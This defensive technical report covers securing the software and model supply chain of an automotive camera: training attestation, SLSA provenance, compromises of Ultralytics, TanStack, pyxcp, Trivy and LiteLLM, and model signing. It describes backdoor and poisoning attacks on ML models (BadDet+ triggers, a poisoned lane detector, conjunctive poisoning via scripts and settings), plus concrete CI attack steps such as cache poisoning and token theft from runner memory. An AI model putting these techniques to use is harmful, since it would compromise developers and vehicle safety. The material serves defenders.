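In October 2025, the team compared its fields with the two standards. SPDX 3.0 could hold most of the basic information about a model's identity and test results, while CycloneDX 1.6 had little in common with the team's fields. The team also found that neither standard explicitly called for security evidence, such as the output of these checks. An AI-BOM in either format can therefore look complete even if nobody has tested it.

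### Attesting a training run

An AI-BOM lists the data used to train a model. To support this record, the supplier can have the training system sign a statement about each training run.

1. A service that the engineers cannot modify starts the run from an approved version of the training code.
2. The service hashes the starting checkpoint and the dataset list. It compares each image and label with the list as the run reads them, and stops the run if one does not match.
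3. When training ends, the service hashes the new checkpoint and signs a statement containing all of these hashes.
4. The pipeline refuses any checkpoint without such a statement.

This is much stronger than a record written by the training script, because anyone who can edit the script can make it report the wrong dataset. But outsiders still have to trust the service. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a checkpoint's hash does not show whether the described procedure produced it, and because training does not repeat exactly, a carmaker cannot check by running the procedure again. A processor that signs a statement about the software running on it could reduce the need to trust the supplier's administrators, but the carmaker would then have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

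The signed statement also has to cover the training code. BadDet+ needs marked objects in the training images, but hostile code could draw the marks in memory after the images had passed their hash check. The stored dataset would remain clean and the signed statement would be true, so somebody would have to read the code to find the attack.

Models are also difficult to trace because each derives from several sources. The camera's detector comes from a published checkpoint, the supplier's images and the training code, and the checkpoint has its own sources at another organization. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing attestation frameworks, including SLSA and in-toto, cannot represent this kind of lineage. The supplier can link its own statements by hash, but the chain stops at the published checkpoint if the publisher attested nothing.

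Fine-tuning on clean images does not make up for missing records of the checkpoint's training data. When Liao and colleagues retrained their poisoned lane detector on clean data for 50 passes, the attack's success rate fell only from 74% to 64%. The supplier could therefore have perfect records of its own million images and still ship a backdoor that came with the checkpoint.

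## Build provenance: signed packages that carried malware

The camera's supplier downloads most of the packages on its training and build machines ready-made from public stores such as the Python Package Index (PyPI) and npm, the main store for JavaScript. Build provenance links each package to the source code and build service it came from. This helps the supplier decide whether to trust the package, which pinning does not do. However, between December 2024 and December 2026, attackers repeatedly published malware with valid provenance, most recently in a library that engineers use to calibrate vehicle control units.

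### How a build service makes the record

Suppose the camera's image-decoding library is an open-source project on GitHub, and its maintainers release version 2.2. They build it with GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. A workflow file in the repository lists the build steps.

1. A maintainer merges a change, and GitHub starts the release workflow on a temporary virtual machine called a runner.
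2. The workflow compiles the package. The build service hashes the result and writes an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open format for claims about software. The statement's subject gives the package's name and hash, and the rest records the source, the builder and the parameters of the build.
3. The run asks GitHub for an identity token (an OpenID Connect, or OIDC, token). This is a digital pass that expires within minutes and names the repository, workflow and branch that the run belongs to.
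4. The run creates a new signing key and presents the token to Sigstore, a free public signing service. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the key to that workflow for ten minutes. The run signs the statement and throws the key away, so a thief cannot find a permanent signing key.
5. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log, from which nobody can quietly delete it.
6. The supplier downloads the package and the attestation. Its pipeline hashes the package, checks the signature, certificate and log entry, and compares the claims with a policy.

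The table shows such a statement, with invented values.

| Claim | Value in the statement | Supplier's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | imgdec 2.2 and its hash | The hash matches the downloaded file |
| Source | The imgdec repository, at commit 7c1f... | It is the official repository |
| Builder | A runner hosted by GitHub | It is the builder the project normally uses |
| Parameters | Workflow release.yml on the main branch | It is the release workflow, on that branch |

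The pipeline has to apply the policy because anyone with a GitHub account can get a valid signature on a package built from their own repository. If the pipeline accepted every valid attestation, it would also accept attestations from impostors.

### SLSA Build Levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation for grading how far users can trust build provenance. Its Build track has three levels above Level 0.

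| Level | What it requires | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces provenance, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from a commit that is not in the public repository | Anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Changes to the package after the build | An attacker who gets code into the build |
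| 3 | The platform also isolates runs from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Changes during the build, even by an insider or someone with stolen credentials | Malicious source code |

In the example, the run that compiles the library also holds the token and signs the statement, so it reaches Level 2 at best. Any code that gets into the run can use the token too. At Level 3, the platform observes the build and signs the statement from a part that the build cannot reach. The provenance statement does not include the level, so the supplier has to find out for itself which level a builder meets.

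### Ultralytics, December 2024

The Python package ultralytics trains YOLO models and exports them to small devices, so the camera's supplier could easily have it on its training machines. In December 2024 an attacker put malware in four ultralytics releases. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* describes how provenance helped investigators work out what happened.

The project used Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named workflow that identifies itself with a short-lived token. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had valid attestations. From these and the Sigstore log, investigators could tell that the project's own workflow had published both versions, not someone with a stolen password. The malicious code must therefore have been in the source repository or entered during the build. Investigators later found that the attacker had targeted the build's cache, files that GitHub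 Actions keeps between runs to save time.

Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and matched nothing in the source repository. The attacker had uploaded them directly with an API token, a long-lived upload password. The project had not revoked the token, possibly because it dated from before the switch to Trusted Publishing, and the workflow could still read it. Because the attacker already had the token, repairing the workflow alone would not have shut them out.

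A supplier that required an attestation from the project's usual workflow would have rejected versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 but accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. PyPI expects uploads with stolen tokens to become less effective once installation tools keep a record of each project's usual provenance.

Checking for a missing attestation works only for projects that already attest their releases. In May 2026 an attacker uploaded malicious versions of another Python package, durabletask, without a workflow run. According to StepSecurity, a company that secures build pipelines, the project's normal workflow also published with an API token, so a missing attestation would not have looked unusual.

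### TanStack, May 2026

TanStack is a set of open-source JavaScript libraries for web applications. They would not run in the camera, but the supplier might use them in a web page where staff label road images. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). SLSA's analysis of the attack describes three steps.

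1. TanStack had a workflow that measured the size of its packages whenever an outsider proposed a change. It used a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which gives a run the security privileges of the main repository. The attacker proposed a change, and the workflow ran the attacker's code.
2. The code put altered files in the cache, under the name that the release workflow would look up. GitHub shares the cache between workflows with different triggers, so the next release run loaded the altered files.
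3. The release workflow had permission to request an identity token. The attacker's code searched the runner's memory, found the token, and used it to publish to npm and to sign through Sigstore.

OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) notes that the attacker copied the memory-search method verbatim from a March 2025 attack on a popular GitHub Actions component.

The malware stole passwords and access tokens from developers' machines and build servers. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that the security company Wiz attributed the attack to TeamPCP, a group Wiz also linked to the compromise of the vulnerability scanner Trivy. Attackers got into the GitHub environment of the software company Grafana Labs and demanded a ransom. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack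 npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found no unauthorized access to customers' production systems.

The packages' signatures were genuine, but according to SLSA the packages did not have valid Level 3 provenance, although StepSecurity and others described them that way. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and the build broke three of the isolation rules for Level 3.

| Level 3 rule | What happened |
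|---|---|
| One build must not be able to put false entries in another build's cache | The run for the proposed change poisoned the release workflow's cache |
| A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as a signing key | The attacker's code took the token needed for signing |
| One build must not be able to influence the environment of a later one | The attacker's code waited in the cache until the release run loaded it |

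The SLSA project has an interest in defending its own specification, but the specification had banned cache poisoning since version 1.0 in 2023, before the attack. The claim that Level 3 would have stopped this attack is therefore convincing for the route the attacker took. It does not cover the unsafe trigger, which is outside SLSA's scope and could have exposed other credentials. Reaching Level 3 on GitHub also takes some work, since a project has to call a shared workflow instead of writing its own. It then has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

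A strict policy at Level 2 would not have blocked the malicious packages. The attestations named a GitHub-hosted runner, the repository TanStack/router, and the workflow release.yml on the main branch. Those were the correct values, so a check for the expected builder would have passed.

Both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, which the attestations didn't show. The workflow's tests failed, but only after the attacker's code had used the token. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes, but the usual tools for checking provenance ignore a run's status. Such an alert would also miss a more careful attacker who left the tests working.

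TanStack has since removed the `pull_request_target` trigger, pinned the outside components of its workflows to exact commits, and started scanning its workflows for unsafe settings.

### pyxcp, December 2026

Automotive engineers use the XCP protocol to read measurements from a vehicle's control unit, adjust its parameters and write new programs to its memory. The Python library pyxcp implements XCP. The camera's supplier might use pyxcp on a test bench, where malware would run on a computer connected directly to control units.

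Endor Labs, a security company that detected the malicious release, reconstructs the attack from GitHub and PyPI records in *pyxcp 0.31.1 Malware*. All times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2 | Someone with access to the maintainer's GitHub account creates temporary branches that print the repository's secrets to the build logs |
| December 6 | Someone registers the domain that will supply the malware |
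| December 8 | More branches print secrets; late in the day, the attacker pushes the malicious code to the main branch |
| Five minutes after version 0.31.1 reaches PyPI | Endor Labs flags it |

The branches printed the secrets in base32, which encodes data as letters and digits. GitHub hides known secrets in its logs by looking for the original text, so encoded secrets can still appear. The first of these runs took place six days before the release. An alert for unfamiliar branches that read secrets might have given the maintainer time to recover the account.

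The attacker did not need a PyPI token because the project's workflow published to PyPI on every push to the main branch, with no further condition and no reviewer. The workflow built version 0.31.1 and attested it as usual. On Linux machines with x86-64 processors, importing the library started a hidden downloader, which fetched another program and ran it. The attacker had also written a Windows downloader, but a mistake in their packaging rule left it out of the published files.

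A public report in the project's issue #351 lists the malware's hashes, and the maintainer removed the code in pull request #352. PyPI no longer offers 0.31.1, and the last clean version is 0.31.0.

On its page for an earlier, clean version of pyxcp, PyPI uses such an attestation to confirm only that a file with a given hash came from the named publisher, and links to a list of caveats. A visitor who saw the same confirmation beside version 0.31.1 could easily have mistaken it for a safety check.

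Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes another malicious release with valid provenance, this one on npm.

### Did provenance fail?

Each of these attacks distributed malware in signed packages, and many people would take the signature as a sign of safety. The usual reply is that provenance proves where a package came from, not that the people behind it had good intentions. Infosecurity Magazine quotes StepSecurity as saying of TanStack that provenance identifies the pipeline that produced a package but cannot confirm that the pipeline was behaving as intended.

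The attestation for the malicious pyxcp package was accurate. The project's own workflow built the package from the project's main branch, which contained the malware.

The attestations in the TanStack case tied the packages to the project's main branch, but the malware had come in through the cache, so someone reading the source code on that branch would have found nothing wrong. SLSA calls the attestations accurate because they record what the build platform observed, and the repository, workflow and builder were correct. SLSA's view is too generous to provenance, because users check it to learn whether a package came from the named source, and the malicious part did not. The same is true of Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. Level 2 provenance therefore reliably identifies the pipeline that signed a package, but users need Level 3 for strong grounds to believe that the named source produced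 it.

We can't tell from these cases how often provenance fails, because nobody writes an incident report when a pipeline rejects an impostor's package for lacking the right provenance. SLSA describes Level 2 as effective against dependency confusion, in which an attacker registers a fake package and hopes that a build system will download it instead of the real one, because the attacker cannot produce provenance from the real project's repository. The Ultralytics investigation is direct evidence of another benefit, since investigators used the attestations to work out where to look.

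### What would have stopped each attack

The table applies five controls to the four sets of malicious releases, assuming that users enforce each control rather than merely collect the records.

| Control | Ultralytics, poisoned cache | Ultralytics, old API token | TanStack | pyxcp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation from the expected workflow | No | Yes | No | No |
| Level 3 build provenance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
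| Source attestation showing a second person's review | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Required reviewer before publishing | Probably not | No | Perhaps | Yes, if the attacker controls only one account |
| Independent rebuild from source | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A source attestation is a signed statement about how a commit entered a repository. It can record who wrote the commit, whether somebody reviewed it and whether the branch was protected at the time. SLSA version 1.2 defines such records in its Source Track. A pyxcp user's policy could have required a reviewed commit and rejected the attacker's direct push. An attestation also has an advantage over a repository setting. Someone using a hijacked account may be able to switch off branch protection, push a change and switch protection back on, but a record of continuous protection would show the gap.

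Source attestations would not have stopped the attack through the poisoned caches, because the commits were genuine. They would have stopped the releases made with the old Ultralytics token, but only because those releases had no matching commit, and the simpler requirement for build provenance would have stopped them too. If one person maintains a library, nobody else can review the changes, so a policy requiring source attestations would also reject every legitimate release.

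A required reviewer is easier to set up. GitHub can hold a publishing job in a protected environment until a named person approves it, and PyPI can refuse uploads from jobs outside that environment, but the project has to configure both. During the Ultralytics investigation, PyPI noticed that its site did not warn maintainers who had set up the environment on GitHub but not required it on PyPI, although this made no difference to the attack.

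A reviewer approving a release sees the source code but not the contents of a cache. In the Ultralytics attack, a reviewer would probably have approved what looked like an ordinary release. At TanStack, the result would have depended on how the project divided its workflow. If the tests ran in a separate job without the token, their failure could have stopped the release before anyone approved it. If the publishing job loaded the poisoned cache, approval would have given the attacker the token.

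A second person would have seen the malicious code in pyxcp if they had looked at the release and the hijacked account had been unable to approve its own release or remove the approval rule. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to push and to approve malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. Stolen tokens are a growing problem because each theft can lead to another. After an earlier attack on LiteLLM, PyPI (2026) explained that the malware steals tokens from developers who install it, and the attackers use those tokens to compromise more packages.

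In independent rebuilding, someone outside the project compiles the same source on separate machines. The rebuilder does not use the project's cache, so the malware in the TanStack packages and in Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 would not have reached the rebuilt versions. Users can install the rebuilt package instead of the original. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same recorded inputs always produce identical bytes, they can also compare the two packages and treat any difference as a warning. Without reproducibility, harmless differences such as timestamps make the comparison much harder, but the rebuilt package is still free of malware from the project's cache.

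Rebuilding pyxcp 0.31.1 from source would not have exposed the malware, because the rebuilder would have compiled the same malicious code from the main branch. A matching result would have given users more confidence in the package.

No single control in the table covers all four cases, but independent rebuilding and an enforced review of the source would together have covered them. Both are expensive, and a rebuild protects only users who wait for it. Few companies could check every attestation for every package they depend on. SLSA proposes that a trusted verifier do this once and sign a short summary, which others can check. A carmaker could accept such a summary from the camera's supplier, but would then depend on the supplier's judgment about which packages were good enough.

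### Rules for the camera's packages and its own builds

The supplier can rebuild the few libraries that go into the camera's firmware from source its engineers have reviewed, and apply less demanding rules to the hundreds of packages on its training machines and test benches.

The most useful low-effort rule is to pin every package by hash and never install the newest version automatically. A test bench pinned to pyxcp 0.31.0 would have kept that version on December 8. The supplier can also wait a few days after a release before updating. GitHub reviewed its advisory on the TanStack packages less than five hours after their publication, and Endor Labs flagged pyxcp even sooner. Waiting helps only against malware that others find quickly, and it delays security fixes, so an engineer needs a way to approve an urgent update early.

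For each package with provenance, the pipeline should store the expected repository, workflow and branch, and stop if any of them changes or the attestation disappears. An engineer should also compare each new version of the package with the previous one. The TanStack attacker added a 2.3-megabyte file of obfuscated code to each malicious package, which would be hard to overlook in such a comparison.

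The attack on TanStack's build service would work just as well on a pipeline that builds firmware, so the supplier's own build service needs the same protection. Release builds should start with an empty cache, or at least one that test runs cannot write to. Tests should run in a job without access to signing credentials, and a separate service should sign the firmware after the build. If the signing key is in the build machine's memory, one malicious package among the build tools could sign an image that every camera would accept.

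## A compromised vulnerability scanner: Trivy, March 2026

Vulnerability scanners run on many of the machines that build and publish software, so an attacker who controls a scanner may be able to reach the secrets on those machines. Trivy is a widely used open-source scanner from Aqua Security. In March 2026, attackers published versions of Trivy that stole passwords and keys while scanning. Within days, the theft led to malicious releases of the Python library LiteLLM.

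### From a stolen token to 76 moved tags

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that the attackers first gained access in late February, when they exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub Actions workflows and stole a privileged access token. On March 1, the Trivy team disclosed the incident and replaced its credentials, but it missed some that the attackers could still use. The team also did not revoke all the old credentials at the same time, so the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new ones, as OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* notes. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) recommends revoking every credential before issuing any replacement. This stops releases in the meantime, but it leaves attackers without a working token to steal the new credentials.

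On March 19, the attackers used their remaining access to change two GitHub Actions, ready-made steps that other projects call from their workflows. One, setup-trivy, installs the scanner, and the other, trivy-action, runs it. Many workflows name an action by a version tag such as 0.34.2, and anyone with sufficient access to the action's repository can move a tag to a different commit. The attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags and all 7 of setup-trivy's to malicious commits. Aqua Security also gives the number of trivy-action tags moved as 75, in a passage based on the security company Socket's analysis. About 40 minutes later, Trivy's release automation published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4.

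| Component | Malicious from (UTC) | Until (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivy-action tags | March 19, 17:43 | March 20, 05:40 | 12 hours |
| setup-trivy tags | March 19, 17:43 | March 19, 21:44 | 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | March 19, 18:22 | March 19, 21:42 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Images on Docker Hub | March 19, 18:24 | March 23, 01:36 | 3 days 7 hours, possibly with gaps |

Aqua Security says the attack was contained at about 20:38 on March 19, but the malicious trivy-action tags stayed available for nine more hours. Docker reports that on March 20, after Aqua Security's first cleanup, the attackers again pointed the "latest" tag at malicious content on Docker Hub, a public store of container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run). On March 22, the attackers uploaded two more malicious images and made some of Aqua Security's internal repositories public.

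### Why the scans looked normal

For each trivy-action tag, the attackers took the project's current code and replaced one file, the script that starts the scan. Roughly the first half of the new script stole secrets, and the rest was the ordinary scanning code. Pipelines therefore received a list of vulnerabilities and passed or failed as usual. Microsoft (2026) observed the attack on build machines that companies ran themselves and confirmed that the workflows finished successfully with the expected output.

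The attackers also copied the author, dates and message of the commit that each tag had previously pointed to. Git allows this because it accepts any name and date for a commit. A careful reader could have noticed that the forged commits lacked the GitHub signature the originals had, or that a commit dated 2021 followed one from March 2026. But few engineers recheck the history of a tag they have used for years.

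On GitHub's machines, the script read secrets from the memory of the program that runs the job. On companies' machines, it searched the disk for passwords, cloud credentials and private keys. It encrypted the data, sent it to a web address that resembled Aqua Security's, and deleted its temporary files.

Like other hostile releases, the malicious version had no CVE on the day it appeared, so another scanner would probably have missed it. GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), a copy of a GitHub advisory on the attack, has a publication date of March 24, but most users needed the warning five days earlier.

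The attack worked so well because the easiest place to run a scanner is the release pipeline, which also holds the keys that sign or publish the product. The scanner has to read the source code, the lock files and often the finished image, and a gate needs its result before every release. It doesn't need the keys, but any program in the same environment may be able to read them. Replacing Trivy with a competitor would not fix this. Microsoft reports that the same campaign reached KICS, a scanner from Checkmarx, on March 23.

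### LiteLLM, March 24

LiteLLM ran Trivy in its pipeline to check its own code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses in that pipeline: all steps shared one environment, the environment variables included long-lived publishing credentials, and Trivy was not pinned to a specific version. They believe a malicious version of Trivy ran during a scan and copied the credentials.

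On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and they uploaded 1.82.8 soon afterward. Both versions contained a program that stole credentials. The attackers did not need to change LiteLLM's source repository or use its release workflow.

Dholakia and Jaff write that PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time fits the download count better. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so there would have been only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes even if every installation had fetched a malicious version. PyPI estimates that between 40% and 50% of installations did not specify a version and took the newest.

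LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that users of its official container image were not affected because the image pins its dependencies and does not rely on the malicious PyPI packages. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) lists only the two Python packages as affected, but it refers readers to LiteLLM's update, so it is weak confirmation.

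The image probably escaped the malware, but pinned dependencies are only part of the reason. The malware was in LiteLLM itself, not in one of its dependencies. If the image's build took LiteLLM from the source repository, it would have avoided the malware whether or not those dependencies were pinned. The outcome also depended on what the attackers chose to do. According to Dholakia and Jaff, the shared environment held the credentials for publishing container images too, so the attackers could have uploaded a malicious image, and pinning inside the genuine one would not have stopped them. Users who built their own images during the attack with an unpinned copy of LiteLLM could have received the malware.

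### If the firmware signing key had been there

Suppose the camera's supplier ran trivy-action on its own build server on the evening of March 19, and the firmware signing key was in a .pem file on the same server. The malware searched for .pem, .key, .p12 and .pfx files, which commonly hold private keys. It also collected GitHub secrets passed to the scanning job, so storing the key as one of those would not have protected it.

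With the key, the attackers could sign their own firmware. To deliver it, they would still need either access to the update server, whose password might be on the build server too, or physical access to a car. The build server might also hold credentials for the storage with the labeled road images, which would let the attackers alter the training data without changing the firmware.

The supplier might never find out whether the attackers had copied the key. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore advises organizations to treat every secret an affected environment could reach as exposed and to replace it immediately. The supplier can replace a PyPI password in minutes, but to replace a firmware key it has to put a new public key into every camera. It has to send the new key in an update signed with the old one, which the attackers may also hold, and a car parked offline for months still accepts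 updates signed with the old key. Some chips store the public key, or its hash, in memory that the factory can write only once. A camera with such a chip can change keys only if its designers reserved space for a spare.

One scan is enough to incur this cost, even if nobody ever misuses the key. The supplier therefore has more reason than a web company to keep its signing key away from its scanner.

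### Pinning by hash

A workflow that pinned trivy-action to the full hash of a good commit was much safer, because an attacker who moves a tag cannot change what a hash refers to. For LiteLLM, pinning Trivy to an earlier version would probably have prevented the theft of the publishing credentials. Pinning takes the least effort of the defenses considered here, and it would have worked from the start of the attack.

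The pin has to cover everything the action downloads. Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* warns that trivy-action commits from before April 9, 2025 called setup-trivy without pinning it. A workflow pinned to one of these commits ran a safe trivy-action that could still fetch a malicious setup-trivy. A workflow that pinned the action but was set to install the newest scanner could have received Trivy 0.69.4.

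The pinned version also has to be clean. An engineer who looked up the hash behind a tag on the evening of March 19 would have pinned the malware. Docker recommends checking signed provenance, where it exists, as well as the hash.

GitHub's "Immutable" label turned out to be a poor substitute, because it is evidence only that a tag will not move, even if the tag already points to malicious code. Tag 0.35.0 was the only trivy-action tag that the attackers did not move. Docker and Aqua Security both credit GitHub's immutable releases feature, which locks a release's tag, though Aqua Security also gives another explanation, that the attackers used this tag's commit as the base for their forgeries. But GitHub showed the "Immutable" label beside the malicious tags too, possibly because the attackers had locked them after moving them.

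Approving publishers is also weaker than approving exact versions. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, had allowed its projects to use actions from "verified creators". According to its *Trivy Security Incident*, the foundation disabled all of these actions during the investigation and warned projects that their builds might fail. The camera's supplier should decide in advance what its release gate does if the supplier has to switch off the scanner. Blocking ordinary releases until a replacement works is safer than skipping the scan.

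### Short-lived credentials

The attackers stole their first token in late February and still had working access on March 19. LiteLLM's publishing credentials were still valid on March 24, 33 hours after Aqua Security had removed the last malicious Trivy images. If LiteLLM had used Trusted Publishing, which issues short-lived tokens, the attackers could not have kept a stolen token for later use.

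The attackers could still have used a short-lived credential immediately, as the attacker at TanStack did. Short-lived credentials therefore work best when the scanner runs in a job that has no permission to request them.

Older credentials can also remain elsewhere. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after March, but a separate compromise followed that October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains how an attacker started from a key the company had exposed in May and never revoked, and got the official pipeline to build and sign a malicious release.

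### A scanner without secrets or a network

A scanner can do its job on a separate machine with a read-only copy of the code and no passwords or keys. With that setup, the March 19 malware could have stolen the source code, which for the camera includes the model, but no signing or publishing key. The machine has to be separate because the malware searched memory and files as well as environment variables, so removing secrets from the variables is not enough. It should also be new for each scan, so that nothing remains from earlier jobs. LiteLLM made a similar change after the attack, and now runs scans in isolated environments and keeps its release process in a different repository.

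Without a network connection, the malware could not have sent the source code anywhere either. A partial block is less reliable, because if the malware could not reach its usual address and had a suitable GitHub token, it created a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the stolen data there. A firewall that allowed only GitHub would have allowed this upload.

Scanners need fresh vulnerability records, but another job can download the database and pass it to the scanner as a file. This also removes an objection to pinning, because the supplier can keep the same scanner program for months and still update the records every day.

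Even when isolated, a malicious scanner could leave a serious flaw out of its report, and the gate would pass the release. The Trivy malware did not do this. The supplier can guard against crude versions of this attack by regularly scanning a test project with known flaws and stopping the pipeline if any are missing from the report.

### Signing keys in separate hardware

A hardware security module is a device that stores a key and computes signatures without releasing it. The build server sends the module the hash of a firmware image and receives a signature. If the supplier had used one, there would have been no key file for the malware to copy, and the supplier would not have had to replace the public key in every camera.

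However, if the build server can request signatures at any time, malware on it can too. The attackers could then have obtained a valid signature on their own firmware, and cameras would accept that firmware until the supplier blocked it. The damage is more limited than with a stolen key, because the attackers can sign only while they have access, and the module can log each request for the supplier to check against its list of releases.

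The module should therefore accept requests only from the separate signing service, which should run no outside tools. The service would compare the hash with the approved release and wait for a person to confirm it. Aqua Security similarly kept the build of its commercial products separate from open-source Trivy, with no shared repositories, secrets or signing systems, and found no indication that the attack had reached those products. This is the company's own finding, although an outside response firm, Sygnia, assisted with the investigation.

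### Waiting before an update

PyPI recommends a "cooldown", in which installation tools ignore any package published within, for example, the last three days. This would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM versions, because PyPI blocked them within hours. A similar rule for the scanner would have kept out Trivy 0.69.4. Aqua Security's commercial version of Trivy never included 0.69.4, because it lags behind the open-source version and takes in new code only after a security review.

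A cooldown alone would not have protected against the moved tags, so it needs to be combined with pinning. A workflow that used trivy-action 0.34.2 received the malware the next time it ran, although as far as its engineers could tell it was installing nothing new.

The three-day cooldown also depends on somebody else finding the malware during the wait. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* attributes the discovery of the LiteLLM attack to a bug in the malware, which started new processes endlessly until the machine crashed. Better-written malware might have gone undetected for more than three days. Researchers scan new PyPI packages for malware, so detection does not depend entirely on people who install early, but the camera's supplier cannot count on the malware being found in time.

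Waiting is riskiest when the new release is an urgent security fix. On October 15, 2026, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) passed on advice to install LiteLLM's patch immediately. A company with a three-day cooldown would have stayed exposed to flaws that attackers could already read about. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents make this worse, because a published patch can show attackers how to build an exploit before users have upgraded. LiteLLM now gives some organizations fixes for its most severe flaws before publishing them.

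Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, skip the cooldown for security updates by default. The camera's supplier could skip it too when an independent database lists the flaw. An urgent label in the release notes is not enough, because an attacker who controls the project can write the notes. After comparing the new version with the old one as usual, an engineer should try it first on a machine without secrets. If the release contains many other changes, the engineer can apply only the fix to the pinned version.

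The delay matters most for software that outsiders can reach over a network, such as a web page where contractors label road images. A three-day delay hardly matters for a library in the camera's firmware, because the supplier can run its safety tests during the wait, and those tests will usually take longer than three days.

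## Signed weights and the quantized model that ships

The supplier's firmware signature covers whatever .pte file the build put into the image, but it doesn't show where the weights came from or who changed them. Some publishers now sign their models, so the supplier can check a downloaded checkpoint before fine-tuning it. But that signature no longer matches once the file changes, and the supplier has to change it because the camera cannot run the checkpoint.

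### One signature for a folder of files

A published model is usually a folder containing weights, settings and sometimes scripts. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing the whole folder at once. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe the format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents a free tool for signing models this way.

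1. The publisher's tool hashes every file in the folder and lists the names and hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a company certificate, an ordinary key or a short-lived Sigstore certificate. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
3. The user's tool checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

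NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* uses DashCamNet, a dashcam model in ONNX format, as its verification example. IBM signs its Granite language models, although its *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that automatically signed each upload with the uploader's identity.

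NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's NIM software compares downloads with checksums automatically, but users must check the signature in a separate step. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the command-line tool for this step had a bug before version 1.0.1: it could report that verification had passed after a signature check had failed, and exit with the code for success. A gate that relied on this exit code would have accepted a tampered model. The supplier can guard against such bugs by regularly testing that its gate rejects a model with one altered byte.

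Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, measured up to 26 seconds to hash a language model with about 1.6 billion weights. They want systems to check a model every time it is loaded, because an insider can alter the file after the first check. To make this practical, they moved hashing to the graphics processor, which made it up to 269 times faster. The camera's detector is much smaller, so an ordinary processor can hash it fast enough for the supplier to repeat the check.

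As with signed packages, a valid signature on a model does not prove that its contents are sound. Google (2025) notes that users can trust a signed model only if nobody has compromised the infrastructure that trained it. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, treats a basic signature as the first of three levels. The second adds signed links between related models, and the third adds detailed attestations that software can compare with a policy.

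### Settings outside the signature

A model's output also depends on files other than the weights. In a language-model application, a template turns the user's text into a prompt, and a script may edit the answer. The camera might have a settings file with the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian. An attacker who raised this threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 could stop the camera from reporting many pedestrians without changing any weights.

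In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested an attack through such files on 15 models that process text or images. They hid a marker in the script and put two hashes in the settings file, one computed from the marker with a secret key and the other from the script. If both hashes matched when the application ran, the script altered the model's answer, for example by adding a banner. The attack would be hard to spot by reading either file alone.

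In the main test, on five models, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases with no defense, and in 75% to 82% when a signature covered the weights but not the script or settings. The signature did not cover any file the attacker had changed, so the drop is not evidence that partial signing gave some protection. Arif and colleagues attribute the figures below 100% to the way software formatted, read or filtered the answers. Accuracy tests would not have helped much either, since accuracy on a standard test of classifying film reviews fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%.

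If the signer is honest, signing the complete folder blocks the attack, because any edit to the script or settings changes a hash. The attack is also more complicated than necessary, since someone has to supply the secret key to the running application. An attacker who only wanted to raise the camera's threshold could edit one number in an unsigned file.

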